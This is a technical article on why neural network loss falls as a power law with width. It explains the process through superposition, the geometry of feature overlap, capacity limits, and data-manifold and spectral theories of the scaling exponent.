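The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average one, so at least one pair of directions must overlap by κ or more. Lloyd Welch published this lower bound, known as the Welch bound, in 1974. When n is much larger than m, κ² is close to 1/m.

For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, κ² is 900 / (100 × 999), or 0.0090, which gives an overlap of 0.095 and an angle of about 85 degrees. In 400 dimensions, κ² is 600 / (400 × 999), or 0.0015, which gives an overlap of 0.039 and an angle of about 88 degrees. Quadrupling the width reduces the squared overlap by a factor of 6, rather than 4, because 400 dimensions are 40% of the 1,000 needed to remove all overlap. With 50,000 directions, the same change in width reduces κ² from 0.0100 to 0.0025, a factor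 of almost exactly 4.

Directions chosen at random in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. In 100 dimensions this is 0.0100, only about 10% above the minimum for 1,000 directions. In a talk on their paper, Liu and colleagues noted that random directions and the best possible ones follow the same law. The average squared overlap can therefore fall as 1/m even if training doesn't find an optimal arrangement. Training can still reduce the loss by making the overlaps more equal or by moving the large ones to features that rarely occur.

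The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has a mean squared overlap of 0.375, the smallest possible value, but some pairs of features overlap much more than others. An arrangement with the smallest possible average and overlaps that are all the same size is called an equiangular tight frame. The six lines that connect opposite corners of an icosahedron form one in three dimensions, with overlaps of size 0.447. In m dimensions, such a frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, which is 55 in 10 dimensions and 5,050 in 100. If a network has more than about m²/2 features, some pairs must overlap by more than κ.

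Liu and colleagues explain that the 1/m law is compatible with exponential growth in the number of nearly perpendicular directions, because the law applies when the number of directions is fixed and the exponential growth applies when the tolerance for overlap is fixed. Among n random directions, the largest squared overlap is roughly proportional to ln n / m. Doubling m therefore only halves the squared overlaps if n is fixed, but at a fixed tolerance it allows n to be squared, so that a thousand directions can become a million. Scaling curves correspond to a fixed n, since the data contain the same features whatever the size of the network.

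### From overlap to loss

Overlaps between features can increase the loss. Suppose that only feature j is present, with strength v. The output for any other feature i should be zero, but the network computes ReLU(v W_i · W_j + b_i). If the bias is zero and the overlap is positive, the squared error is v² (W_i · W_j)², which is of order 1/m.

However, the network makes n − 1 such false readings at once, and their total can be large. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, one feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 9. Even if the ReLU removes the half that comes from negative overlaps, the rest gives a loss of about 6 for an input with one active feature. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1.33, so the biases have to remove most of the interference for the network to do better.

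Liu and colleagues argue that the best biases are negative and about as large as the overlaps. An idealised case shows how this leads to 1/m scaling. Suppose all directions have length 1 and all overlaps have size κ. A single active feature has a strength of at most 2, so no false reading exceeds 2κ. Setting every bias to −2κ removes all the interference but makes the reading of the active feature too low by up to 2κ. The remaining loss comes entirely from this correction and is at most 4κ². For 1,000 features, this bound is 0.036 in 100 dimensions and 0.006 in 400.

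The argument depends on the ReLU and on sparse inputs as much as on geometry. For features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the error of the best linear readout is proportional to n − m. With n = 1,000 features, going from m = 100 to m = 400 dimensions would reduce the error by only a third. They also point out that bounds on overlap do not directly limit the error of a nonlinear readout. The 1/m law for the loss is therefore a well-motivated estimate that the Welch bound alone does not prove.

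When several features are active, their interference adds up. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, treat the sum as Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the number of active features and to κ². Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no bias can remove all of it, and the best bias grows slowly with the ratio of absent to present features. For equally frequent features, and a network wide enough to represent all of them, they obtain a loss of

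L ≈ (2/3) (E²/m) ln(n/E),

with their result converted here to the summed error that Liu and colleagues use. The formula applies when E is well above 1 but far below m, and m is far below n. It again falls as 1/m, and the losses of their trained networks with 10,000 features agreed well with it.

The two studies differ on how fast the loss grows with E. In networks with 1,000 features and a frequency exponent a of 1, Liu and colleagues found that the loss grew roughly in proportion to E as E rose from 1 to about 7.5. In the formula of Guo and colleagues, the loss grows almost as fast as E². These results do not contradict each other, because the formula assumes equal frequencies and a larger E. In both studies, E changes the size of the loss but leaves the width exponent at about 1.

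Language models minimise the negative log probability of the next token instead of the squared error. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss depends on the overlaps in the same way. They take the final matrix of a language model, which has one row W_i for each token, and suppose that the hidden vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token. The loss is then

ln(1 + Σ_(j≠i) exp(W_i · W_j / ‖W_i‖ − ‖W_i‖)).

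When overlaps are small, each exponential is approximately a constant plus a term proportional to the overlap and a term proportional to its square. If directions filled the space evenly, positive and negative overlaps would cancel in the linear term. They don't cancel entirely in language, because tokens such as "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like" and so have related directions. Liu and colleagues assume that the remainder reflects such patterns in the text and does not depend on width. The main effect of width then comes from the squared overlaps, which scale as 1/m. The assumption is reasonable but untested here. A wider model might learn more accurately which tokens belong together, in which case the remainder would also change with width.

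### Networks with 10,240 features

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 10,240 features and eight widths, doubling from 8 to 1,024. They used three very different frequency profiles:

- exponential, with p_i proportional to e^(−i/400);
- power law, with p_i proportional to i^(−1.2);
- linear, with p_i proportional to n − i.

The 400 most common features account for about 63% of all occurrences in the exponential profile, 85% in the power-law profile and 8% in the linear one. For each profile, Liu and colleagues trained one set of networks with γ = 0.1, which produced weak superposition, and another with γ = −1, which produced strong superposition. Each network trained for 20,000 steps on 2,048 inputs per step. Training with up to four times as many steps or inputs per step did not change the final loss.

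Under weak superposition, only the power-law profile gave a power law for the loss. Even there, the formula α_m = a − 1 would predict the slope poorly. It gives 0.2, which assumes infinitely many features. With 10,240 features, the total frequency of the missing ones falls with an average exponent of 0.40 between widths of 64 and 1,024, the range Liu and colleagues used for their fit.

Under strong superposition, all three frequency profiles gave approximate power laws, with exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 for the exponential profile, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power-law profile and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the linear profile. This is the strongest evidence for the theory from the toy model, because such different frequencies would probably not produce nearly the same exponent if missing features caused the loss.

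The exponent for the linear profile, however, is below 1 by about twice its stated uncertainty. The finite number of features does not explain the shortfall, since κ² falls with an average exponent of 1.02 over the full range of widths. Liu and colleagues also fitted only the part of each curve that looked straight, leaving out the two narrowest networks for the power-law and linear profiles. A law that holds for many features in many dimensions may well fail at a width of 8, but choosing the range this way makes the exponents somewhat less certain than their error bars indicate.

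### The rule for the width exponent

To find out when the exponent differs from 1, Liu and colleagues trained smaller networks with 1,000 features and six widths from 10 to 100. They combined 17 values of the frequency exponent a, from 0 to 2, with 10 values of γ, from −1 to 1.

The weak-superposition networks behaved as the theory of missing features predicts, with a loss close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the features they did not represent. The loss was slightly higher because the networks did not always choose exactly the most frequent features. To test the exponent, Liu and colleagues picked the nine combinations of a and γ that came closest to the ideal case of m perfectly stored features and no others. All nine had an a above 1, and their exponents were close to a − 1. This selection fairly tests the formula where its assumptions hold, but it does not show that weak superposition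 usually gives a power law. When γ was near 1, the networks dropped features they had room for, and the loss often did not follow a power law.

With strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 until a reached about 1.5 and then increased. Liu and colleagues summarised the results in a rule:

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(a − 1)}.

The two regimes therefore have quite different exponents for the same data:

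| Frequency exponent a | Width exponent, weak superposition | Width exponent, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no power law | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the most relevant to language if token frequencies, which have an exponent close to 1, are a reasonable proxy for feature frequencies. A width exponent of 1 is also close to what Liu and colleagues report for several families of language models.

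Liu and colleagues explain the rule by dividing the features into two groups. In the trained networks with strong superposition, row lengths clustered just above and just below 1. The longer rows mostly belonged to the more frequent features, which they call strongly represented. There were about m²/2 of these features, close to the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame, or all n if m²/2 was larger than n. Their mean squared overlap was close to κ², and in most cases the overlaps were more equal in size than those of random directions. If these features cause most of the loss, the loss should fall as 1/m.

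The shorter rows belonged to the rarer features. These crowded into a smaller part of the space and overlapped much more, in some cases almost completely. In the worst case, their overlaps don't shrink with width at all, and each occurrence of such a feature costs a fixed amount. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2:

Σ_(i>m²/2) p_i ∝ (m²/2)^(−(a−1)) ∝ m^(−2(a−1)).

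This is the tail sum from weak superposition with m²/2 in place of m. A network of width 40 would represent about 800 features well instead of 40. The exponent doubles because the cutoff grows as the square of the width.

These two estimates explain where 1 and 2(a − 1) come from, but not why the exponent should be the larger of the two. The total loss is the sum of the two groups' losses. When two power laws are added, the one that falls more slowly dominates at large sizes, so the combined exponent should approach the smaller value. For a = 1.2, the rare features would contribute a term proportional to m^(−0.4), which should eventually outweigh the 1/m term from the frequent ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training makes the group with the faster-falling loss dominate, which describes the results but does not follow from the two estimates.

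For the rule to hold, each estimate has to be too pessimistic in the range where the other one applies. When a is below 1.5, the rare features must interfere less than in the worst case. This is plausible, since even random directions have squared overlaps that fall as 1/m. When a is above 1.5, the frequent features must interfere less than the 1/m estimate implies. This is possible at least in the extreme case where a is so large that only one feature ever occurs, because a network of any width can then reproduce that feature perfectly, without interference.

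Guo and colleagues give a more precise account for frequencies that are only slightly unequal. They find that more frequent features take up more of the hidden space, so they receive less interference and need a weaker correction. The overall loss is lower than for equal frequencies, by an amount that grows with the variance of the frequencies. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that their own division into two groups is too simple, and that the room a feature receives probably shrinks gradually as the feature becomes rarer.

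The second half of the rule also rests on a narrow range of sizes. With 1,000 features, m²/2 exceeds n once the width passes 45, so the two widest networks in the experiment had room to represent every feature strongly. Liu and colleagues ran a second set of networks with widths from 50 to 150, all of which had enough room. The exponent was still about 1 for a below 1.5, but above 1.5 it increased only a little and stayed below 2(a − 1). The 2(a − 1) value therefore seems to apply only when there are more than about m²/2 features. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens drops below that limit at a width of 316, far less than the width of a large language model, though more abstract features could be numerous enough to exceed it.

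### Limits of the toy model

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve their model mathematically. They describe the rule for α_m as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the exponent changes from 1 to 2(a − 1). They also did not establish why language models would have strong superposition. The toy networks had it because of the negative γ, but developers normally train language models with ordinary weight decay or none. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities, may encourage superposition because it suppresses small errors well. Another possible reason is that language is sparse, meaning that only a few of all possible tokens matter for predicting the next one.

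The toy model only has to preserve the features it receives. It has no layers that compute new features from old ones, as a language model does. Liu and colleagues treat errors in computation as a separate part of the loss that depends on depth, but do not derive how fast that part shrinks.

They also did not study how the loss depends on the amount of data or training time. They expect the exponents for data and training time to be equal because every training step uses the same number of new examples. Under strong superposition, both exponents would depend on how the angles between features change during training, which the Welch bound does not describe. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) examines that process in a related model.

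An exponent of 1 can also arise without superposition. If many neurons perform the same task and each adds some independent noise, averaging their outputs makes the squared error inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of superposition, in which many features share too few dimensions. Both mechanisms produce the same slope, so telling them apart requires measuring the overlaps or changing the number of features.

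## How many features fit, and whether their number drives the loss

A wider network might have a lower loss because it represents more features, or because it represents the same features with less interference. Both explanations appeal to capacity, but researchers use that word for several quantities that grow with width at very different rates. The survey by Shi and colleagues lists seven. For a width of 4,096 (about 6.4 billion parameters in a 32-layer transformer), the counts range from 4,096 features to an 18-digit number.

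### Counting directions

The strictest count requires features to have perpendicular directions, so a network of width m can store at most m of them. A network of width 4,096 can store 4,096 features and read each one exactly, regardless of which others are present.

At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can be equiangular, which for a width of 4,096 is 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656, or about 2,000 times the number of perpendicular directions. At this limit, each pair would have an overlap of 0.0156 and an angle of 89.1 degrees. Most spaces have no arrangement that reaches the limit. Doubling the width doubles the number of perpendicular directions but roughly quadruples this limit.

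The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension m if their overlaps may differ and only have to stay below some tolerance ε. Two random directions overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, a set without any larger overlap must exist as long as n is below e^(mε²/4). In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees 28,000 directions for a tolerance of 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for 0.2. These are minimums, because the argument uses random directions and a careful arrangement can fit more.

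All three counts are based on pairs of directions, but a network has to read features from sums of directions. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present, its reading is correct and the other two are negative, so a ReLU recovers the input exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows add up to zero, which is also the hidden vector for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. How many features a network can use therefore depends on how many are present at once.

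Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, relates the number of features to the width needed to recover them. If at most k of n features are active, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for exact recovery, provided that the feature directions are suitable and the decoder searches for a sparse set of features that reproduces the hidden vector. If the decoder is a single linear map, the width must grow almost as k², according to a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that Shi and colleagues cite.

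These results show how width has to grow, but not how many features a given model can hold. With 400 active features, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for 11 million possible features if the constant in front of k ln(n/k) were 1, but for only 67,000 if it were 2.

### Dividing the width among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues proposed a measure of capacity for individual features in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). As Shi and colleagues present it, the capacity of feature i is

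C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and less if it overlaps with any of them. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 2/5. One can read C_i as the fraction of a dimension that belongs to the feature, since the capacities of all features never add up to more than m.

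Which capacity explanation is right depends on how training divides the total capacity among features. A network of width m can give m features a full dimension each, or give all n features a fraction m/n of a dimension each. Doubling the width doubles the total in both cases, so the total can't distinguish between the explanations.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide dimensions among features in a quadratic toy model. The most important features each get a full dimension and the least important get none. Features in between get a fraction of one, but only if their kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Rare features easily meet this condition. In the toy data of Liu and colleagues, a feature present in 0.5% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 360. The exact threshold applies only to the quadratic model, but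 it helps explain why sparse data favour superposition.

### Storing features and computing them

The features discussed so far were already in the hidden vector, but a language model also has to compute new ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog", which is the logical AND of two others. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) showed that computing features takes far more width than storing them. A network needs a width of order log F to store which of F yes-or-no features are present, if only a few are present at a time. It needs a width of at least order √(F log F) to compute F features that are each the AND of two inputs. A network of width m can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features.

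The proof is based on the amount of information in the weights. Suppose that one architecture must be able to compute any list of F ANDs, in any order, with the right weights. There are F! possible orders, so the weights need about F log F bits just to specify the right one. A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, F log F can't exceed order m². Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width of order √F log F. These networks give exact answers as long as no more than two inputs are active.

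To turn the limit into a number, we need to know how many bits a parameter holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

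At 2 bits per parameter, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 33.6 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 1.7 million outputs. The number of outputs is not far below the limit of 8.4 million equiangular directions, but this is a coincidence, because the first number comes from counting weights and the second from geometry.

The measurements also fit the quantization model's assumption that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, since stored knowledge grew in proportion to model size. But they don't show that storage limits the loss on ordinary text, because both groups chose data that a model could learn only by memorising, whereas much ordinary text follows general patterns.

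A result in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni and colleagues, at first seems to contradict Adler and Shavit's limit. A single layer must compute the AND of every pair of n input features. In the basic construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its inputs are present. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons that receive both. When the inputs are in superposition, a related construction needs a width of only √n, up to logarithmic factors, to compute about n²/2 outputs.

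That is far below order √(F log F), but the tasks differ. Adler and Shavit's networks must be able to compute any list of pairs, so their weights have to specify which one. This isn't necessary when the list is always all pairs. For circuits of many layers, in which errors can build up, Hänni and colleagues need a width of about F^(2/3), which is more than Adler and Shavit's √F log F.

We can learn little from either result about networks of realistic size. If each input has its own neuron, the width in Hänni and colleagues' construction grows only as the eighth power of log n, but for a million features that power is already about 25 billion. *Compressed Computation* (2025) concludes more qualitatively that because a network can store exponentially more features than it can compute, training probably puts strong pressure on it to compute with as few neurons as possible.

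Hänni and colleagues also found that a layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. So reading a feature from a layer doesn't prove that training put it there or that later layers use it, which complicates counting the features of trained models.

### From partial to full representation

None of these limits determines how many features a network will represent after training. Guo and colleagues measured this number in the toy model of Liu and colleagues. Their main example had 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. They trained without weight decay, so only the loss influenced the lengths of the rows W_i. Each row started with length 1 and a random direction.

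In narrow networks, training split the features into two groups. The rows of one group kept a length of order 1, while those of the other shrank almost to zero. The features all had the same statistics, so only chance can have determined which ones the network dropped. Guo and colleagues measured the number of represented features by

r = (Σ_i ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴.

If k rows have the same length and the others are zero, r equals k. The count r was above m at every width, so even the narrow networks were in superposition, though not strong superposition. As the width increased, r rose continuously until it reached n. In networks with a width of 350 or more, all the rows had nearly the same length, and the networks represented every feature.

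Liu and colleagues used a modified weight decay to keep the rows at a length of about 1, and left open whether networks would represent every feature without it. Guo and colleagues partly answer this question by showing that wide toy networks do, at least when all rows start at that length.

The transition happens because representing a feature has a cost as well as a benefit. A dropped feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width. A represented feature suffers from interference, which decreases with width, and it also causes interference in the other represented features. If the network represents a fraction f of the features, the approximation of Guo and colleagues gives

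L(f) = (4/3) E (1 − f) + (2/3) (E²/m) ln(n/E) f²,

converted here to the error summed over all features. The first term is the loss from dropped features and the second is the loss from interference. The fraction with the lowest loss is f = m/m*, up to a maximum of 1, where

m* = E ln(n/E)

is the critical width. Substituting this fraction gives the loss on each side of the transition:

- below m*, L = (4/3) E (1 − m/(2m*));
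- above m*, L = (2/3) E m*/m.

For 10,000 features, 50 of them active, m* is 265. The formulas then give these values:

| Width m | Features represented | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 25% | 58.4 | |
| 132 | 50% | 50.1 | −14% |
| 265 | 100% | 33.3 | −33% |
| 530 | 100% | 16.7 | −50% |
| 1,060 | 100% | 8.3 | −50% |

The formulas assume that E is large and that n is much larger than E, so they are only a rough guide, especially in narrow networks. For example, they imply that r is exactly proportional to m, but in the trained networks the ratio r/m was highest near the transition. Guo and colleagues also solved their approximation numerically, without these simplifications. The numerical solution closely matched both the number of represented features and the loss, overestimating the loss only slightly for wide networks. It did so because the approximation treats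 interference as Gaussian. The directions in the trained networks made large positive interference, which the ReLU lets through, rarer than in a Gaussian distribution.

The critical width has the same form as the width compressed sensing requires, with E in place of k. Training therefore starts to favour representing every feature at roughly the width where a decoder could recover them all.

The transition is delayed when the number of active features varies more from input to input, because interference is then worse on inputs with many active features. Unequal feature frequencies also delay it, because the network represents the most frequent features first and needs a greater width before the rarest ones are worth including.

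The transition remains clear up to a frequency exponent a of about 1. With an exponent of 2, row lengths vary gradually from feature to feature even in narrow networks, so no natural cutoff separates represented features from dropped ones. The exponent for tokens is close to 1, near the edge of the range where the distinction makes sense.

### More features or less interference

When features are equally frequent, the table shows that doubling the width from 66 to 132 doubles the number of represented features but reduces the loss by only 14%. The added features increase the interference, which cancels half of what the network gains by representing them. Doubling the width from 530 to 1,060 adds no features, but the loss halves. The 1/m law holds only where the number of represented features has stopped rising, so growth in that number can't be its cause.

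When features differ in frequency, a narrow network's loss comes mostly from the features it drops and depends on how common those features are. This is the tail sum from the weak-superposition theory, but starting at rank r instead of rank m. Both capacity explanations can therefore be right about the same network, one below the critical width and the other above it.

The number of well-separated features can also matter when all features are represented. Liu and colleagues attribute the width exponent of 2(a − 1) for steep frequency profiles to this number, which is about m²/2. With a = 1.75, doubling the width quadruples the number of well-separated features, though the network still represents the same n features in total. The total frequency of the remaining features, which overlap more, then falls by a factor of 4^0.75, or 2.8. The loss falls directly because there is less interference,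 but the exponent is set by how many features avoid strong interference.

The lower exponent in their networks with widths from 50 to 150 supports this account, because widening those networks could not raise the number of well-separated features further. But the exponent for steep frequency profiles was still above 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that the most frequent features keep gaining room at the expense of the others, which would make the frequent features' interference fall faster than 1/m.

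The count of m²/2 is less certain than the change in the exponent. Liu and colleagues counted the features with rows longer than 1, which were mostly the more frequent ones. But in the networks of Guo and colleagues, the more frequent of the represented features had slightly shorter rows, because a smaller negative bias needs less extra length to offset it. The two studies differed in weight decay, the number of active features and how unequal the frequencies were, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Row length is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a network represents a feature, and it would be better to count features by their overlaps.

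There is some evidence that the number of features matters more when a network has to compute them. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the set-up had unintentionally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

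Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the task without the mixing and varied the loss function. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the others, as in weak superposition. When they raised the errors to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead of squaring them, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily, so training favours small errors on every feature over dropping some features entirely.

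Squared error thus led to overlapping features in the storage task but dropped features in this computation task. A network that computes one feature per neuron and drops the rest would improve with width because it would compute more features. The experiments used a single small network size, so they don't provide a scaling exponent. Language models minimise the negative log probability of the next token, and it is not clear which of these loss functions is most similar to that one.

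### How the loss depends on the number of active features

The loss grows almost as E² in the formula of Guo and colleagues, but only in proportion to E in the networks of Liu and colleagues. In the formula, having more active features means that more readings can be wrong and that each reading picks up interference from more of the other active features. The number of errors and the size of each squared error both grow in proportion to E, so the total grows as E². The formula also has a logarithm because of the negative bias, which distorts the readings of active features more as the bias grows.

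When a feature is active alone, the error that the bias causes in its reading doesn't depend on E. If inputs with a single active feature dominate, the loss grows in proportion to E because such inputs become more common. Liu and colleagues assumed exactly one active feature in their derivation and kept E below about 7.5 in their experiments, whereas the quadratic formula is meant for much larger values of E.

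The smaller range of E probably explains only part of the difference. Suppose that the error per active feature grows as 1 + E, where the 1 comes from the feature itself and the E from the other active features. The total loss would then grow as E(1 + E), making it about 32 times as large at E = 7.5 as at E = 1. If the loss were proportional to E, it would be only 7.5 times as large.

Unequal frequencies are a likely second reason. Liu and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 features and a frequency exponent of 1, so the 30 most common features account for 53% of all occurrences. Their network, of width 63, has enough room to keep those 30 nearly perpendicular to every other feature. About half of the co-occurring features would then cause little interference.

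The transition may also have affected the result. With 1,000 equally frequent features, the critical width rises from about 7 at E = 1 to 37 at E = 7.5, and unequal frequencies raise it further. A network of width 63 could therefore get close to the transition as E increases. Below the transition, dropped features cause most of the loss, and their contribution is proportional to E. The modified weight decay makes this less likely in the networks with the strongest superposition, because it keeps the rows of rare features from shrinking. Nobody has yet varied E in both set-ups with the same frequencies and weight decay, which would show how much each difference contributes.

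The number of active features also affects which explanation would apply to a language model. If the formula for the critical width held for a width of 4,096 and a million equally frequent features, the model would represent all of them as long as no more than about 545 were active at once on average. With ten million features, the limit would still be about 405, so the total number of features matters much less here than the number active at once. Unequal frequencies would lower both limits.

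## The view that the exponent comes from the statistics of the data

Several theories hold that the data determines how fast the loss falls as a network's capacity grows. The fact that capacity is limited does not determine this rate by itself. One reason to suspect the data is that architecture seems to matter little. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, improved with size at about the same rate as transformers over a wide range, with losses that differed only by a roughly constant factor. The two architectures are very different but were trained on the same text, so the text could explain the shared rate. A geometric law such as the 1/m law could also apply to both, so the observation is only suggestive.

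### Fitting a function on a data manifold

A colour photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but almost every random setting of those numbers looks like noise. Realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the objects, the lighting and the camera angle. They lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. The intrinsic dimension of this surface, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

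Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the parameter exponent α_N from this dimension. They assumed that a network maps its inputs onto the manifold and approximates the desired output piece by piece. Take the manifold to be a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and cut it into small cubes of side s. There are s^(−d) of them. If the network needs a fixed number of parameters for each piece, then N is proportional to s^(−d), and

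s ∝ N^(−1/d).

If the network's output were constant on each piece, it would be off by an amount proportional to s, because a smooth function changes roughly in proportion to distance. But networks with ReLUs produce piecewise linear functions, which can match the slope as well as the value. The remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to s². Squaring it gives the loss:

reducible loss ∝ (s²)² = s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d), so α_N = 4/d.

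The loss used for language models gives the same exponent, because its excess over the floor grows as the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities. With d = 8, for example, α_N is 0.5. Halving the side of every piece takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16.

The argument gives an upper limit on the loss, so α_N is at least 4/d. It should equal 4/d if the function has no structure that makes it easier to learn. Suppose instead that the output is the sum of two functions, one of three inputs and one of six others. The network can then learn each function separately. The manifold has nine dimensions, but the exponent should depend only on the six-input function.

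To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d without using the loss. They took the hidden vectors of a trained network and, for each one, divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio should exceed μ for a fraction μ^(−d) of the vectors. For example, it should exceed 2 for a quarter of the vectors if d is 2 and for about one in a thousand if d is 10.

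The theory fit results on synthetic data well. A random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 active inputs produced the targets, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension was close to 4/α_N throughout. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as the theory predicts. In tasks that added up separate functions, the function with the most dimensions determined the exponent.

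The results on real images were more mixed. The exponent and the dimension agreed well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, although the networks overfitted somewhat. The power laws were less clear on three other image collections.

For language, the exponent was far from 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whereas Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply a dimension of about 53 if it equaled 4/d. They noted that the result still satisfies the inequality, but they did not know why the gap was so large.

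The gap is larger than that comparison suggests, because the theory concerns the reducible loss, while 0.076 is the exponent for the total loss. With the Chinchilla exponent for the reducible loss, 0.35, 4/α_N is only about 11. A dimension of 90 would give an exponent of 0.044, and halving the reducible loss would then take about six million times as many parameters, compared with about seven times as many at the measured exponent. A single dimension may also be a poor description of text. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of about 7 when they used the tokens of one continuous passage instead of tokens from different texts.

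### Limits from variance and from resolution

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Sharma et al., 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. If D examples are spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A large network that interpolates well between examples should therefore also have a data exponent of 4/d. Bahri and colleagues call this scaling resolution-limited, because one resource is practically unlimited and the other determines how finely the network can resolve the manifold.

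Bahri and colleagues contrast this with variance-limited scaling, in which one resource is fixed and the other grows far beyond it. If the dataset is small and fixed, a network's predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data as its width grows. A network of finite width deviates randomly from this limit with a variance proportional to 1/m, so the gap between its loss and the limiting loss shrinks as 1/m, whatever the data. Similarly, if the network is small and fixed, the gap shrinks as 1/D as the dataset grows. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 in both cases across a range of datasets, architectures and loss functions.

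Strong superposition also gives a width exponent of 1, but under very different conditions. In the variance-limited experiments on width, the networks were much wider than their training sets of about 100 examples, and only the gap to the infinitely wide network's loss fell as 1/m, not the whole reducible loss. Language models have widths in the thousands and train on billions or trillions of tokens. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore considers the resolution-limited regime the more accurate picture for capabilities, although theorists have studied the variance-limited regime more.

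Two experiments by Bahri and colleagues support the idea that the inputs set the resolution-limited exponent, α_D. Grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories changed the performance but not α_D, while adding random noise to the images of CIFAR-10 strongly affected it. The network also had some influence. α_D rose with width up to a critical width, and learned features gave noticeably better scaling than random ones. The relation between α_D and the measured dimension was also less clear on standard image collections than in the synthetic tasks.

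### Eigenvalues of the data

Under suitable training conditions, a very wide network behaves like a linear model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of functions of the input. The covariance matrix of these functions describes how they vary together across the data. Each eigenvector is an independent direction of variation, and its eigenvalue λ_i is the amount of variation in that direction. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

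Bahri and colleagues observed that spectra often follow a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)). If a model can fit the first K directions and misses the rest, then

reducible loss ∝ λ_(K+1) + λ_(K+2) + … ∝ K^(−α).

This is the tail sum from weak superposition, with eigenvalues in place of feature frequencies and 1 + α in place of a. A model's parameters and its data both limit the number of directions it can fit, which gives α_N = α_D = α. On a d-dimensional manifold, the eigenvalues of a smooth model must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+r/d)), where r measures the smoothness. If they fall no faster than that, α is r/d, which is inversely proportional to the dimension, as in the manifold theory.

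Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out a model of this kind for any combination of model size and amount of data. The data come from n hidden features whose variances fall as a power of their rank. The network turns each input into N fixed, random features and trains a linear readout on D examples. As Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, summarise the result, the loss is proportional to

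(1/N + 1/D)^α.

Either N or D can limit the loss. With D fixed, enlarging the network helps until N is well above D, and then the loss levels off. It is most efficient to increase N and D in proportion, which agrees with the roughly constant ratio of tokens to parameters in the Chinchilla law.

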